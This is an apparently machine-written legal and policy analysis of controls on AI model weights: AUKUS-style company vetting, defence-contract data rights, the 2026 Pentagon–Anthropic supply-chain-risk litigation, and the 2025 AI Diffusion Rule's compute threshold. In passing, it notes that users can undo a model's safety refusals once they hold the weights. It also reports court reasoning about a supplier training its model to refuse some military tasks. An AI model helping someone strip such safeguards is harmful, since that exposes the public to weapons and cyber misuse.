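A list of approved countries is easy to apply because an exporter can quickly look up the destination. However, under such a list, a careless start-up in London gets the same treatment as a well-guarded data centre there, and a careful company in an unlisted country gets no benefit. The AUKUS exemption depends on both the country and the company. Congress required each government to bring its controls up to an American standard, and the governments then vet individual companies.

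Vetting would work better for weights than for access to models through a website. A developer that places its weights with a few foreign cloud companies could wait for officials to check each one. The AUKUS scheme took about sixteen months to reach 700 organisations, so a developer could not wait for officials to check millions of ordinary users. Vetting every customer would therefore make sense only for a few especially dangerous uses, or for versions of a model with fewer safeguards.

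A rule that approves companies would also need to settle which of their employees may see the weights. Australian companies still have this problem under the exemption, and AI laboratories with international staff would have it too. The rule could let an approved company clear its own staff by background checks instead of nationality, as parts of the ITAR already allow for some dual nationals.

### Conditions that follow a model

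The State Department's final rule confirms that an article made abroad from American technical data remains under the ITAR even if the data was shared under the AUKUS exemption. A British manufacturer still needs American permission to sell the article to a German customer, but it can sell to an Authorized User in Australia without a licence.

Model weights raise the same problem more often, because companies that receive them usually alter them. Suppose a British firm receives an American model and fine-tunes it to read medical scans. If the ITAR condition applied, the firm would need American permission to sell its version to an Irish hospital, even though the hospital wants only the scanning ability. Officials could instead borrow the EAR's percentage threshold for American parts, but it is hard to say what share of a fine-tuned model's value is American.

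Customers who dislike such conditions can avoid them more easily than satellite operators could. A European manufacturer spent years designing a satellite without American parts and only partly succeeded, whereas the British firm could start from a Chinese open-weight model the same day. Strict re-export conditions are more realistic for the few closed-weight models that have no close substitute, and officials would have to relax them as substitutes appeared.

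Regulators writing a licensing rule would also have to decide whether it covers help given without transferring any files. A commenter on the AUKUS rule asked the State Department about a hypothetical American company advising the Australian defence department on a classified electronic system. The commenter thought the company would need a technical assistance agreement even though it would export no American hardware, software or data. The State Department replied that the exemption does not cover classified services for such a system, and that the department regulates defence services partly to control where American "expertise and know-how" goes. That reasoning would apply to a developer's engineers who help a foreign military adapt a model, but it is less clear that it would apply to the model's own answers.

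### Controlling the item or what it can do

Congress controlled satellites by name in 1999, which put television relays under the same law as far more sensitive spacecraft. The 2014 rules separated sensitive satellites from the rest mostly by measurable features, such as the width of a telescope. A control on "large language models" would repeat the 1999 mistake by treating a customer-service chatbot like a model that can break into a bank's computers.

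One of the State Department's recent changes to the Munitions List shows how a legal rule can describe a capability. According to Mondaq's *State Department Issues Two New Rules Amending The ITAR* (2026), one entry had covered uncrewed underwater vessels above 3,000 pounds that could operate for long periods or distances without human interaction. Since October 2026, that entry has covered vessels of up to 8,000 pounds only if they were designed with navigation abilities beyond following waypoints, holding position and avoiding collisions. An AI rule could similarly list ordinary abilities that need no licence and control models that go beyond them.

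The ITAR's usual phrase, "specially designed", fits a vessel's navigation well because engineers design it deliberately. The phrase would not cover a general-purpose model that turned out in testing to be good at finding software flaws. An AI rule would have to refer to test results, and two laboratories could get different results from the same model if one tried harder.

Removing a dangerous feature would not necessarily free the rest of the model from control either. A State Department proposal of October 2026 would release some military equipment from the Munitions List once its owner had removed every feature that made it controlled. Legal 500's *DDTC Publishes ITAR Omnibus Amendments Proposed Rule* (2026) quotes the department's example of an attack helicopter converted to fight wildfires. The helicopter would stay on the list even without its weapons, because engineers designed its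 airframe to carry them. A model trained to refuse questions about toxins is in a similar position if the knowledge remains in its weights and a user can undo the refusals.

Any such list also needs regular revision. The State Department has promised to review the AUKUS excluded list every year for its first five years. Revising the satellite controls took fifteen years because Congress had written them into law. A leading AI model can have publicly available rivals within months, so Congress would do better to set the standard and let an agency change the list.

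## Defence contract data rights and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Export rules determine whether an Ohio company may send a drone drawing to a firm in Bristol. The company's contract with the Pentagon, including standard clauses on who may use the information a contractor delivers, determines whether the Pentagon may pass the drawing to an American competitor. A contract can also limit what the government does with a product, and in 2026 such a limit led to a long legal fight. Anthropic refused to let the military use its AI model Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk.

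### Who may use what a contractor delivers

The standard clauses are in the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS), the Defense Department's additions to the government's general purchasing rules. The DFARS defines "technical data" more broadly than the ITAR, as any recorded scientific or technical information, including software manuals, whether or not it concerns a weapon. A separate clause covers software itself.

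A contractor normally keeps ownership of what it delivers, and the government receives a licence. The breadth of that licence usually depends on who paid for development.

| Category | Who paid for development | What the government may do |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited rights | The government alone | Use the material for any purpose and let anyone else do the same |
| Government purpose rights | The government and the company | Use it freely inside the government, and let outsiders use it for government work but not for commercial products |
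| Limited rights (technical data) | The company alone | Use it inside the government, but not to manufacture the item. Sharing it outside usually needs the company's permission, with exceptions such as emergency repairs |
| Restricted rights (non-commercial software) | The company alone | Run it on one computer at a time, make backup copies and modify it |

Suppose the Ohio company paid to develop its drone's flight controls, the Air Force paid for the landing gear, and they shared the cost of the camera mount. The Air Force could give the landing gear drawings to any manufacturer. It could let a rival use the camera mount drawings to bid for an Air Force contract, but not to sell mounts to film crews. It could not give the rival the flight control drawings so that it could copy the controls.

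Government purpose rights normally become unlimited rights five years after the parties sign the contract that requires the development, although they can negotiate a different period. If the work takes three years, the company has only two years of protection left when it finishes, and after that a rival can also sell camera mounts to film crews.

Officials are supposed to judge funding at the level of the smallest practical part, so the three parts of one drone can fall into three categories. The company must list the restrictions it claims before it wins the contract. It must also mark the material it delivers, because the government can assume it has unlimited rights in unmarked data. Regardless of funding, the government generally gets unlimited rights in the manuals it needs to operate and maintain equipment, and in test results that the contract specifically required.

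Export controls still apply to a drawing when the government has unlimited rights in it, so another American manufacturer that receives the landing gear drawings must follow the export rules.

The Defense Department buys commercial software under the licence that the seller customarily offers the public, unless that licence conflicts with federal procurement law or does not meet the department's needs. If the department wants more rights, it must negotiate for them and may not require the seller to grant them. Software can still count as commercial after minor modifications for the military.

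Only the commercial rule lets a company control the purposes for which the department uses its data or software. When a company delivers a drawing with limited rights, it can stop the Air Force from sending the drawing to a rival, but not from consulting it while planning an attack. A commercial licence can forbid particular uses if the department accepts the terms. Anthropic's limits on surveillance and weapons were terms of this kind.

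### A commercial model adapted with public money

Suppose a company has trained a language model with its own money and sells it to businesses. The Air Force wants a version that helps mechanics repair drones and runs on Air Force servers. The company and the Air Force split the cost of fine-tuning, and the Air Force supplies its maintenance records.

The company keeps its rights in the base weights because no public money went into them. If the weights count as commercial software, the Air Force gets only what the licence allows. Their commercial status is fairly clear if the company already licenses copies to banks or hospitals. It is less clear if other customers have only used the model through a website, since the Air Force would then be the first to receive the file. If the weights did not count as commercial, the default would be restricted rights, which would be nearly useless for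 a model that runs on many machines at once, so the parties would have to negotiate a licence anyway.

Rights to the adapted weights are the hardest to settle. The company could argue that fine-tuning was a minor modification, so its commercial licence still applies. The Air Force could answer that both sides paid for a new product, which gives it government purpose rights. Those rights would allow it to let a rival contractor run and improve the model for government work, and after five years anyone could use the model commercially. Ordinary fine-tuning can change weights throughout the model, so nobody can separate what the Air Force helped pay for from what the company had already built. A broad claim by the Air Force could therefore give others access to the base model as well.

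Engineers can avoid much of this problem by putting the changes in an adapter, a small separate file of weights that works only with the base model. The Air Force would have government purpose rights in the adapter and a commercial licence for the base model. But a rival could do little with the adapter without the base model, so the Air Force would still depend on the company. It should settle the terms of access to the base model before paying for the work.

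It is also unclear whether weights are software. The DFARS defines a computer program as instructions that make a computer perform an operation, and a database as a collection of data that a computer can process. Weights resemble both. If they are a database, the limit of one computer at a time would not apply, and the clause on technical data would probably govern instead. The definitions are older than today's models and do not mention weights, so a careful drafter would name the files in the contract and state the rights in each.

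The training data come from several sources. The maintenance records remain the Air Force's, and the contract would normally stop the company from using them for other customers. If the company wrote example conversations at its own expense, it could keep them or deliver them with limited rights. Examples funded by both the company and the government would probably carry government purpose rights. If the base model learned from books or news articles under licence, the company can give the Air Force only the rights it holds.

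The government would receive a user manual for the adapted model under the commercial licence if the product is commercial, and normally with unlimited rights if it is not. It would also have unlimited rights in safety tests that the contract required. The training recipe is different because, like a manufacturing drawing, it explains how to make the product, and the company has a strong incentive to leave it out of the contract. The government's rights in information are of little practical use if the contract does not require the company to deliver it.

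For the same reason, data rights matter less when the military uses a model through a cloud service and never receives the weights. In that case, the important contract terms cover permitted uses, refusals and the supplier's freedom to change the model.

### "Any lawful use"

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security customers, through other companies' platforms. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the history of the dispute. Anthropic's policy for the military allowed more than its commercial policy did, including foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic could not enforce those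 prohibitions technically, because it could not see what the military asked the model.

The Pentagon had not treated the limits as a security risk. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn, while negotiating to put Claude on a new platform called GenAI.mil, it asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" in place of the limits. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

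Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thought Claude was not reliable enough to choose human targets, given the consequences of a mistake. He also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so a limit to lawful uses would not protect Americans. The Pentagon answered that Congress and the courts decide what the military may do, and that a supplier should not add its own rules.

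Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had already made this a general policy. In a memorandum of 9 January 2026 he ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" provision into "any DoW contract through which AI services are procured". (DoW stands for Department of War, the administration's name for the Defense Department.) The memorandum instructs the department's staff, and a company takes on the obligation only by signing a contract that contains the provision. In March the General Services Administration, which negotiates contracts that agencies across the government can use, proposed a similar clause that would give agencies an irrevocable licence to use an AI system for any lawful government purpose.

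Clauses like these remove the seller's control over what a model is used for, which the commercial licence rule had left open to negotiation. They do not settle who may copy or pass on the model's weights. According to *When Deft Hands Are Needed* in Business Law Today, the Pentagon published a coherent strategy for acquiring rights in AI systems, then pursued a conflicting one through threats and punishment.

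On 24 February Hegseth told Amodei that Anthropic had until 5 p.m. on 27 February to allow all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused. On the 27th President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Both gave the Pentagon up to six months to replace Claude.

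### Two designations under two laws

In early March the department formally notified Anthropic under two statutes, each of which lets it exclude a supplier from sensitive purchases. Anthropic challenged the notices in separate courts, and the results differed partly because the statutes define their terms differently.

Section 3252 of Title 10, which Congress passed to protect military computer systems from attack, covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. Section 4713 of Title 41, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, covers the risk that "any person" may do so. It also covers the risk that someone may "otherwise manipulate" a product to disrupt its function.

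In April the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, refused to suspend the second designation while it considered the case. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military purchasing during the war with Iran, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The Pentagon was still using Anthropic's models to support operations in that war.

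### The California ruling

Judge Rita Lin of the federal trial court in San Francisco ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She held that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and had denied it a fair chance to respond beforehand. She also found that Anthropic did not meet the definition in section 3252, and that the department had admitted procedural errors. She rejected a separation-of-powers claim and some claims against agencies that had done little or nothing.

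The government's entire justification was a four-page memorandum in which Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. But the evidence showed that Anthropic cannot reach Claude once it is installed on a military system, and that the model does not change by itself. A new version must replace the old one completely, and the department and its cloud providers test each version before approving it. By the time of the ruling, the government no longer relied on the claim of backdoor access and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque.

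The remaining issue was trust. Michael had written that the risk grew when Anthropic insisted on its terms and became "increasingly hostile" in the press. He also objected that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation, although Amodei had told the department before the designation that the company had no objection. Lin thought the government's conduct was inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received the notice, Michael emailed Amodei that "we are very close here" on a contract. Agencies later worked with Anthropic on Mythos, its model for finding software flaws. In June, Mythos became a subject of the Commerce Department's export order.

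Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argued the Pentagon's case for the America First Policy Institute, a Trump-aligned think tank. He agreed that officials cannot end judicial review merely by invoking national security, but thought Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty a commander faces when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful uses. That concern is reasonable and justifies choosing another supplier, but it does not justify the requirement Hegseth had announced, that defence contractors stop using Claude even for work unrelated to the military.

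### The D.C. Circuit ruling

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design to stop it from performing tasks the department considered authorised and necessary, according to the Associated Press' *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could interfere with an installed model. The majority relied instead on the company's control over training and future versions, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The majority also cited earlier refusals by Claude that Anthropic had since resolved.

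Anthropic argued that "manipulate" should be read alongside the statute's other dangers, sabotage and malicious code, and so required bad intent. Katsas disagreed. He considered manipulation "a certainty", however good the company's motives, because Anthropic deliberately trains Claude to refuse some requests. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) quotes him accepting that the company acted with "noble intentions". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, disputing that Anthropic met the Act's definition of a supply-chain risk.

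The majority's reasoning is weakest where it moves from the contract's terms to the model's behaviour. Anthropic's two restrictions were promises by the customer, and Claude Gov had no mechanism to detect and stop a forbidden use. The best-known refusals, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, came from the commercial version of Claude. However, the department cannot test a model in every combat situation, and a company that objects to a use might train the next version to avoid it. Michael's memorandum did not address the technical question of how far testing reduces that risk.

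The majority also excused the department's failure to give Anthropic the advance notice the statute requires, because it thought notice would not have changed the decision. It concluded that the designation resulted from Anthropic's refusal of a contract term and had nothing to do with its public advocacy. Lin had drawn the opposite conclusion from the same events. Part of the disagreement is about law, since Katsas could accept that section 3252 requires an adversary and still uphold a designation under the broader Act. But the differences between the statutes do not explain why the two courts read the government's motives differently.

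### What contractors have to remove

The D.C. Circuit ruling leaves a narrower ban than the one Hegseth announced in February. Lin's permanent injunction still blocks the section 3252 designation and the related agency actions, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. Under the surviving designation, a contractor must remove Anthropic's products only when a contracting officer has written the order into its contract, and only from work on that contract.

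For example, the Ohio drone company could still use Claude to answer customers' emails. If its Air Force contract included the order, it could not use Claude to write the drone's software or accept a component whose supplier had used Claude in work under the contract. It would have to make a reasonable inquiry before certifying that it had complied. That may be difficult, because a subcontractor's engineers may use Claude inside another company's programming tool without Claude's name appearing anywhere.

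The data-rights rules and the ban could both apply to the same contract. An Air Force office might have unlimited rights in software that a contractor wrote with Claude's help, yet still have to determine separately whether the contractor broke the ban by using Claude.

### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to reconsider, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* reported the company's further argument that the majority had turned a law aimed at hostile foreigners into one that reaches every government contractor. Anthropic's remaining arguments concerned the missing notice, its right to a fair process and retaliation for its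 speech.

The objection about reach is strong because suppliers often limit their products. A drone maker might program its aircraft not to fly near airports, and a software company might disable a feature it considers unsafe. Under the majority's reading of "manipulate", either could qualify if the Secretary found a national security risk. The Secretary must also conclude that no less drastic measure is reasonably available, but the court accepted his conclusion here even though the department could have bought from another supplier.

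Former CIA director Leon Panetta, other former security officials and a group of Catholic theologians supported a rehearing (Foretek 2026, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). A Trump-aligned think tank opposed it, citing Anthropic's warnings about the dangers of advanced AI (Foretek 2026, *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*). The government filed its opposition on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

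Two days later, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading, Michael told CNBC that the company was "definitely" a supply-chain risk. In remarks reproduced in Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), he claimed that its terms forbid weapons development and battlefield management. That claim is hard to reconcile with the California order, in which Anthropic had agreed to drop everything except the two restrictions, or with RedState's account, in which the company permitted weapons development.

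The court had not announced a decision by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected it to rehear the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. A victory for Anthropic would not oblige the Pentagon to buy Claude or accept Anthropic's terms, and Lin said that nobody disputes the department's freedom to choose its suppliers. A victory would mainly help Anthropic's other customers, who could keep using Claude in their work for the Pentagon unless their own contracts prohibited it.

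## The 2025 export control on AI model weights

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Commerce Department moved to control who outside the United States may hold a leading model's weights. This was a more basic matter than the one the Pentagon and Anthropic argued over, which was what one customer may do with a model. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which lawyers call the AI Diffusion Rule, gave those weights their own export control classification, ECCN 4E091. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* called the restrictions on weights "first-of-its-kind".

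Most of the rule concerned AI chips. BIS controlled chips and weights together because a country can get a model either by training one on enough chips or by obtaining the weights of an existing one. The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, but exporters had until 15 May to comply. By then a new administration had decided not to enforce it, so the control on weights was never tested in practice.

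### Why BIS controlled the weights

An AI model consists of a design, the code that runs it and the weights. BIS reasoned that outsiders can often find the design and code in public documents or work them out, but can produce the weights of an advanced model only by training for months on thousands of advanced chips. Someone who has the weights can also more easily remove the safeguards that stop the model from helping someone make a chemical weapon, for example.

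BIS thought even one leak could be extremely dangerous, because a terrorist group with a copy could keep the model's full abilities permanently. It cited US intelligence assessments that AI could help non-experts develop weapons of mass destruction and could support cyberattacks. It also wanted to give officials time to study each generation of models, and developers time to work on safeguards, before the weights spread abroad.

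Foreign customers could still use the same models over the internet, because BIS put no new restrictions on apps or on application programming interfaces (APIs), which let other companies' software use a model.

### How a developer would count to 10^26

ECCN 4E091 covered, with some exclusions, the weights of models that took 10^26 or more operations to train. According to ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, this threshold comes from a 2023 executive order by President Biden and is also used in a Californian AI law.

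An operation is a single calculation, such as a multiplication, in the main training run or in any later training. Calculations used to collect or prepare the data do not count. BIS gave the example of a simple network layer that connects 1,000 inputs to 1,000 outputs and so has a million weights. For each training example, the computer performs two operations per weight to produce an answer and four to work out how to correct the weights, six million in all. A billion examples would take 6 × 10^15 operations.

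Engineers often estimate the operations needed to train a language model in the same way, counting each token (a word or part of one) as an example. A model with a trillion weights, all active on every token, would take 6 × 10^12 operations per token and reach the threshold after about 17 trillion tokens.

BIS also anticipated that developers might train a small model on a large model's answers, which can cheaply pass on much of the large model's ability. If unpublished answers from one model accounted for more than 10 per cent of the training, the developer had to count the operations used to generate them. If that model's weights were unpublished too, the developer also had to count the operations used to train it.

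Suppose a company spends 9 × 10^25 operations on a large private model and 2 × 10^25 on a small one that learns mostly from its answers. The large model falls just short of the threshold. The small one is treated as having used at least 1.1 × 10^26 operations, so 4E091 would cover it, although it is probably the weaker of the two.

### Who could have received the weights

Exporters needed a licence to send controlled weights to any country, including Canada, and even a transfer between two companies in the same foreign country needed one. The regulations, reproduced in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), set a presumption of denial for recipients based outside the United States and eighteen other places: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom.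 In its introduction to the rule, BIS wrote at one point that it would presume denial for every application, but the regulations applied the presumption only to recipients based outside the listed places.

Companies from the favoured places could usually use a licence exception instead of applying for a licence. The recipient or its ultimate parent company had to be headquartered in one of those places. The recipient could then store the weights anywhere except Macau and the arms-embargoed countries in Country Group D:5, if the storage site met BIS's security conditions. A British bank could therefore have stored a model in a data centre in Brazil, but the exception would not have covered a Brazilian bank, even if it stored the same model in London.

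The security conditions were to apply from January 2026. The site had to meet the US government's standard for its most sensitive unclassified cloud systems, and an accredited outside assessor had to confirm this every year. The server rooms could have no windows, and the site needed either guards on patrol at all hours or an intrusion alarm with a response within 15 minutes. A company that did not meet these conditions would not have qualified, even if its country was on the list.

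The company had to keep the weights on machines that no other organisation used and limit how fast data could leave through every connection to them. If a thief could extract the weights through a connection in six months or less, the company could offer only a narrow API over that connection. A model with a trillion weights at two bytes each takes up two terabytes, so this restriction would apply to any connection faster than about 127 kilobytes a second, which is much slower than ordinary home broadband.

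The company also had to vet staff with unescorted access to the site. It had to exclude anyone who had worked for the government, military or intelligence service of Macau or a D:5 country, and look more closely at anyone who had worked for a company based there. The vetting was based on past employers rather than nationality, on which the ITAR and the deemed-export rules depend.

BIS relaxed the nationality rules for American laboratories too. Under the ordinary deemed-export rule, a laboratory in California would have needed a licence to show controlled weights to a Chinese engineer on its staff. BIS waived this requirement for "permanent regular employees" of companies based in the United States or another favoured place. A visiting student would probably not have qualified. Staff at a Chinese company's Californian subsidiary might have qualified, because the rule was met if either the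 employer or its ultimate parent was based in a favoured place. The waiver let laboratories keep their foreign researchers, but it also left the protection of weights inside the United States to them, because the security conditions applied only to sites abroad.

### Models trained in other countries

BIS extended the control to foreign models through a new foreign direct product rule. Weights produced abroad became subject to the EAR if they met the definition in 4E091 and came from a "plant" that was subject to the EAR or contained a major component that was. BIS had in mind data centres as the plants and chips and servers as the components.

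If a French company had trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations in Marseille on advanced American chips, it would have needed American permission to give the weights to an Indian partner. BIS would have reviewed the application with a presumption of denial. Fine-tuning the model afterwards on other chips would not have changed this. A Chinese company that trained on Chinese chips outside American jurisdiction would not have needed BIS's permission to share its weights.

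BIS also warned American cloud companies that it would treat it as a red flag if they trained a controlled model for the American subsidiary of, say, an Indian firm, because the subsidiary might send the finished weights to its parent. The cloud companies were supposed to ask about the customer's plans, and they risked liability for aiding a violation if the customer exported the weights without a licence.

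### Which models the control left out

The control did not apply to published weights, whatever the model's size. BIS knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10^26 operations at the time, and it judged that open models were less capable than the best closed ones. It also thought that open models benefited small companies and independent safety researchers. BIS presented the exemption as a judgement "for now" and said it would keep monitoring the risks.

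BIS also meant to exempt any closed model less capable than the best published one, since a thief would have no reason to steal it. The regulations did this with another threshold measured in training operations. Officials would estimate how many operations a developer using the most efficient published methods would need to match the best published model on widely used benchmarks. A closed model trained with fewer operations was exempt. The threshold could rise when someone published a better model, but it was not supposed to fall when training methods improved. An exporter could rely on official guidance about the threshold or ask BIS to classify its model.

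The last exclusion covered private versions of published models. A developer could add up to 2.5 × 10^25 operations of its own training, or up to 25 per cent of the benchmark number, whichever was higher. (In the introduction, BIS gave the first figure as 2 × 10^25.) If a published model took 4 × 10^26 operations, a developer could apparently add a quarter of that, or 10^26.

That answer is right only if the benchmark number is also 4 × 10^26, as the table assumes, because the 25 per cent applies to the benchmark number and not to the operations used to train the developer's starting model. If efficient published methods could match the best published model with 2 × 10^26 operations, the allowance would be 5 × 10^25. If they needed 10^26 or fewer, the allowance would be the fixed 2.5 × 10^25.

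| Model | Would 4E091 cover it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Published model, 4 × 10^26 operations | No | Its weights are published |
| Closed model, 3 × 10^26 | No | Below the benchmark number |
| Closed model, 5 × 10^26 | Yes | Above the benchmark number |
| Private version of the published model, 8 × 10^25 extra | No | The extra training is within the 10^26 allowance |
| Private version of the published model, 1.5 × 10^26 extra | Yes | Over the allowance, and 5.5 × 10^26 in total |
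| Private version of an older published model (1.5 × 10^26), 1.5 × 10^26 extra | No | Over the allowance, but the total of 3 × 10^26 is below the benchmark number |

The benchmark also favoured companies that kept their better training methods secret. Such a company could train a closed model with 3 × 10^26 operations that outperformed every published model, and the closed model would still be exempt because officials would compare training operations, not test results.

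### Objections and withdrawal

Nvidia, the leading AI chipmaker, opposed the rule as soon as BIS announced it, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025). Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls* reported that several prominent American AI and technology companies had publicly criticised the rule for holding back American businesses without solving the security problem. When BIS withdrew it, the agency cited concerns that it was suppressing innovation, limiting access to foreign markets and harming diplomacy in the Middle East, South Asia and Europe, according to the law firm O'Melveny.

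The diplomatic complaint is understandable, because the list of favoured places included only ten of the European Union's 27 members and left out Poland, a NATO member. The rule was also stricter for countries like Poland on weights than on chips. A Polish company could have bought chips up to a national cap, but its application for controlled weights would have faced the same presumption of denial as a Chinese company's.

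Most of the objections concerned the limits on chip sales. The control on weights would probably have hurt American companies less, since few of them gave customers copies of their best models and BIS had not restricted online access. Foreign companies and governments that wanted to run a leading model on their own servers had more to lose.

The rule also had defenders. MacKenzie's *Commerce to Repeal AI Export Controls, Hints at Replacement*, written for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, quoted a statement calling the rule "an important step forward" in thinking about global access to advanced technology.

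The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) on 13 May, two days before exporters had to comply with the rule. Jeffery Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, told enforcement officials not to enforce the rule, including the control on weights, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*. An instruction to staff does not change a regulation, so the rule remained formally in place for another eighteen months. A company that sent controlled weights abroad during that time was relying on the government's announcement rather than the text of the law.

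The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) formally rescinded the worldwide chip licence and the AI Diffusion Rule's other regulatory changes in a new rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS also confirmed that it had never enforced them. The new restrictions concern chips and access to the computing they provide, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). BIS did not replace the control on weights.

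### The power to restore it

BIS withdrew the regulation, but ECRA, the statute behind it, is unchanged. ECRA authorises BIS to list items, require licences for them and act without first asking for public comments. BIS used that last power in 2025, when the rule took effect before the comment period began. It could therefore bring back 4E091 as quickly as it created it, perhaps with a different threshold. Unpublished American weights are probably still subject to the EAR as technology, so BIS can also restrict particular recipients or uses without a new classification, as the June 2026 order on Anthropic's models did.

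Foreign weights, such as those a French company trains in France, became subject to the EAR only through the direct product rule for weights, so BIS would need a new version of that rule to control them.

ECRA applies more clearly to the transfer of a file than to the provision of a service. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes earlier BIS advice that providing computing capacity was not subject to the EAR, because the provider sends the user no item. BIS later supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed a new law to regulate such services. This doubt does not apply to sending weights to a server in Mumbai, which is an export in the ordinary sense. A company challenging a restored 4E091 would do better to argue that weights are speech.

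### Training compute as a measure of danger

According to BIS, technical experts across the government agreed that models trained with 10^26 operations would make it much easier to threaten national security. BIS used training compute as "a reasonable proxy" for a model's performance because researchers generally agree that more computing produces a better model for a given design. The measure is also convenient because developers decide how much computing to use before training, so a company would know months ahead whether it would need a licence. BIS promised to consider better measures as they appeared.

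The weak point is the condition that the design stays the same. BIS itself wrote that developers of closed models were getting more ability out of the same computing through private improvements. The Chinese company DeepSeek published R1 within days of the rule. The model competed with leading American models on many tests but took only several times 10^24 operations to train, well under a tenth of the threshold.

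The gap was still there in 2026. ChinaTalk cites estimates by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, that no released Chinese model had used more than roughly 2 × 10^25 operations by October. That includes Kimi K3, which even sceptics rated only about half a year behind the best public models. These are outside estimates, because developers rarely disclose the figures, and a general rating does not show how much a model would help someone attack a bank. But they suggest that developers can roughly match the best public models of half a year earlier with a fifth of the operations that BIS treated as the mark of a dangerous model.

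In a mixture-of-experts model, only a small part of the model works on each token. If a model with a trillion weights uses a tenth of them at a time, it needs about 170 trillion training tokens to reach 10^26 operations, ten times as many as if it used them all. ChinaTalk argues that counting operations therefore makes these models look weaker than they are. The count also omits the computing a model uses after training, and a model that can work longer on a problem can often solve harder ones.

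The threshold would probably also have missed the kind of model that BIS used to justify it. BIS gave the example of a specialised model, trained on chemical or biological data, that helps non-experts make weapons. Such a model can be far smaller than a general one.

Efficient open models would also have undermined the exemption for weaker closed models. Suppose Kimi K3 were the best published model, and published methods could match it with 2 × 10^25 operations. The benchmark number would then be below 10^26, so it would exempt nothing. An American company with a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations would still need a licence, even if anyone could download a better Chinese one. The benchmark number might be higher if Kimi K3's developer, Moonshot, relied on unpublished methods, but officials would have to estimate the number without seeing those methods.

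BIS had argued that controls on models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations would be ineffective because foreign suppliers already offered similar models. By 2026, that argument also applied to some models above the threshold. Training compute is still useful as a first filter because it lets officials identify early, and with little effort, which general models to test. However, it is a poor basis for deciding which weights need a licence without testing the models.

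### China's draft controls on its own models

On 16 October 2026 the Chinese government proposed an export control on AI models that adopted the American threshold. According to ChinaTalk, the Ministry of Commerce's Announcement 48 listed 40 additions to China's catalogue of controlled technologies, 14 of which were bans and 26 of which required a licence. The public had a month to comment on the draft.

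The proposal covers the core technology of any large model that was trained with at least 10^26 operations, has at least two trillion weights, or has a "global leading" level of capability. The ministry defines "global leading" as ranking in the world's top ten in public evaluations, which can cover overall performance, safety, training efficiency or how often people use the model.

The size test matters most for now, because no released Chinese model had reached 10^26 operations by Epoch's estimates, but four had more than two trillion weights, including Kimi K3. Size is easy to measure, and the test catches mixture-of-experts models that a count of operations would miss. But a developer can avoid it by building a slightly smaller model. The top-ten test is harder to evade but much vaguer. Ranking organisations often disagree, and a fairly weak model could qualify because many people use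 it.

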